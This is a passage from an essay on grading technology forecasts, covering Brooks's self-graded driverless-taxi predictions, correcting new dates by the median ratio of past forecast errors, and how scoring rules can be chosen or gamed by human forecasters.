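The scorecard also shows how much freedom people have when they grade their own predictions. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis that let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points would not operate in a major American city before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he did not count it because people help the cars remotely, a kind of case he calls "hemming and hawing". In 2026 he decided that services with remote help would count towards his prediction about 50 cities. This made that prediction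 less likely to come true, but he still expects to be right because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities to fifty in 2027. A grader who applied the looser definition to both predictions would mark the San Francisco one wrong by years. If Brooks had set two levels in 2018, one for cars with nobody inside to drive them and one for cars that need no human help at all, he would not have to choose a definition now.

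In the summer of 2026 he also graded seven predictions before their dates, some of them 18 months early. He is probably right about all of them. But a NET prediction can fail only before its date, so grading it early could miss a failure that happens in the remaining time.

### Correcting dates from past errors

Forecasters who have a record of past forecasts can use its errors to adjust new dates. Taggart and colleagues did this with forecasts of when the wind in Botany Bay, near Sydney, would first exceed 15 knots. They measured the errors in the 2023 forecasts and used them to correct the 2024 forecasts, replacing each single time with a range. For example, a forecast of 8 hours became a range of about 5.9 to 7.7 hours. The average penalty fell from 6.02 hours to 2.66.

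A simpler method is enough for technology forecasts. The forecaster divides each past event's actual wait by its forecast wait, then multiplies new forecast waits by the median ratio. Suppose seven past events took 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.2 times as long as forecast, and two others still haven't happened after more than 2.5 times as long. The median of all nine is 1.5, so a new median date two years away becomes three years away. Leaving out the two open cases would lower the median to 1.3 and make the correction too small. The forecaster can't yet correct a date by which the event is 90% likely, because that correction depends on when the two open events happen, if they ever do.

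The weather service had a year of daily forecasts, and the wind reached 15 knots on 73% of the days. Nine technology forecasts provide far less evidence, and conditions may change. Events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, but a forecaster who moved every AI date later for that reason would have done so shortly before AI research sped up. It is safer to make only part of the correction and to keep separate records for software, physical technology and legislation, since their errors differ.

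### What better grading costs

All this takes work, because the rewritten prediction needs 15 probabilities instead of one sentence, and someone has to search for evidence years after readers have lost interest. Brooks is dropping his long tables after eight years because few dates are left in the near future. A publisher with limited time should start by asking for probabilities at two or three deadlines and recording arrival times, since these changes add the most information for the least effort. Extra threshold levels matter mainly when a prediction contains a number.

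A table also makes a poor headline. "AI agents will learn on the job in 2027" is easier to remember than a 35% chance by October 2027 and a 55% chance by October 2028. A publisher can lead with the median date, about July 2028 in this example, and print the table underneath. But graders can't stop a rival's confident claim about next year from attracting more attention than a late median.

How a publisher averages errors determines which ones matter most. The continuous ranked probability score counts all months equally, so an error of five years on one question outweighs errors of two months on 29 others combined. A publisher who finds that unfair can count errors in proportion to the wait, as Fye and colleagues did with their 30% tolerance. Taggart and colleagues show that a grader may stretch or compress the time scale in this way and still reward forecasters for giving their honest median,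 10% and 90% dates. A score with a cut-off doesn't inform decisions about later years, so medical schools that plan six or seven years ahead can't learn much from scores that stop after three.

Forecasters can exploit a badly chosen score. One method rewards them in proportion to the probability they placed around the time the event happened. When Taggart and colleagues tested a version of it, Penny came first again, because the method rewards forecasts that are too narrow. Forecasters can also improve their average score by adding easy rows to a table, such as 5% fewer failures by 2040. Graders can prevent this by comparing forecasters only on the same rows.

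Hoga and Lehmann showed that impatient forecasters gain by naming dates that are too early if they get their reward as soon as the event happens. Publishing Brier scores only on fixed review dates removes this incentive. A forecaster may care more about the 12-month review than the 36-month one, but honest probabilities still give the best expected score at both.

No scoring rule can stop forecasters from choosing only questions that suit them. A publisher can limit this by letting an outsider write some of the questions and by requiring an answer to each one.
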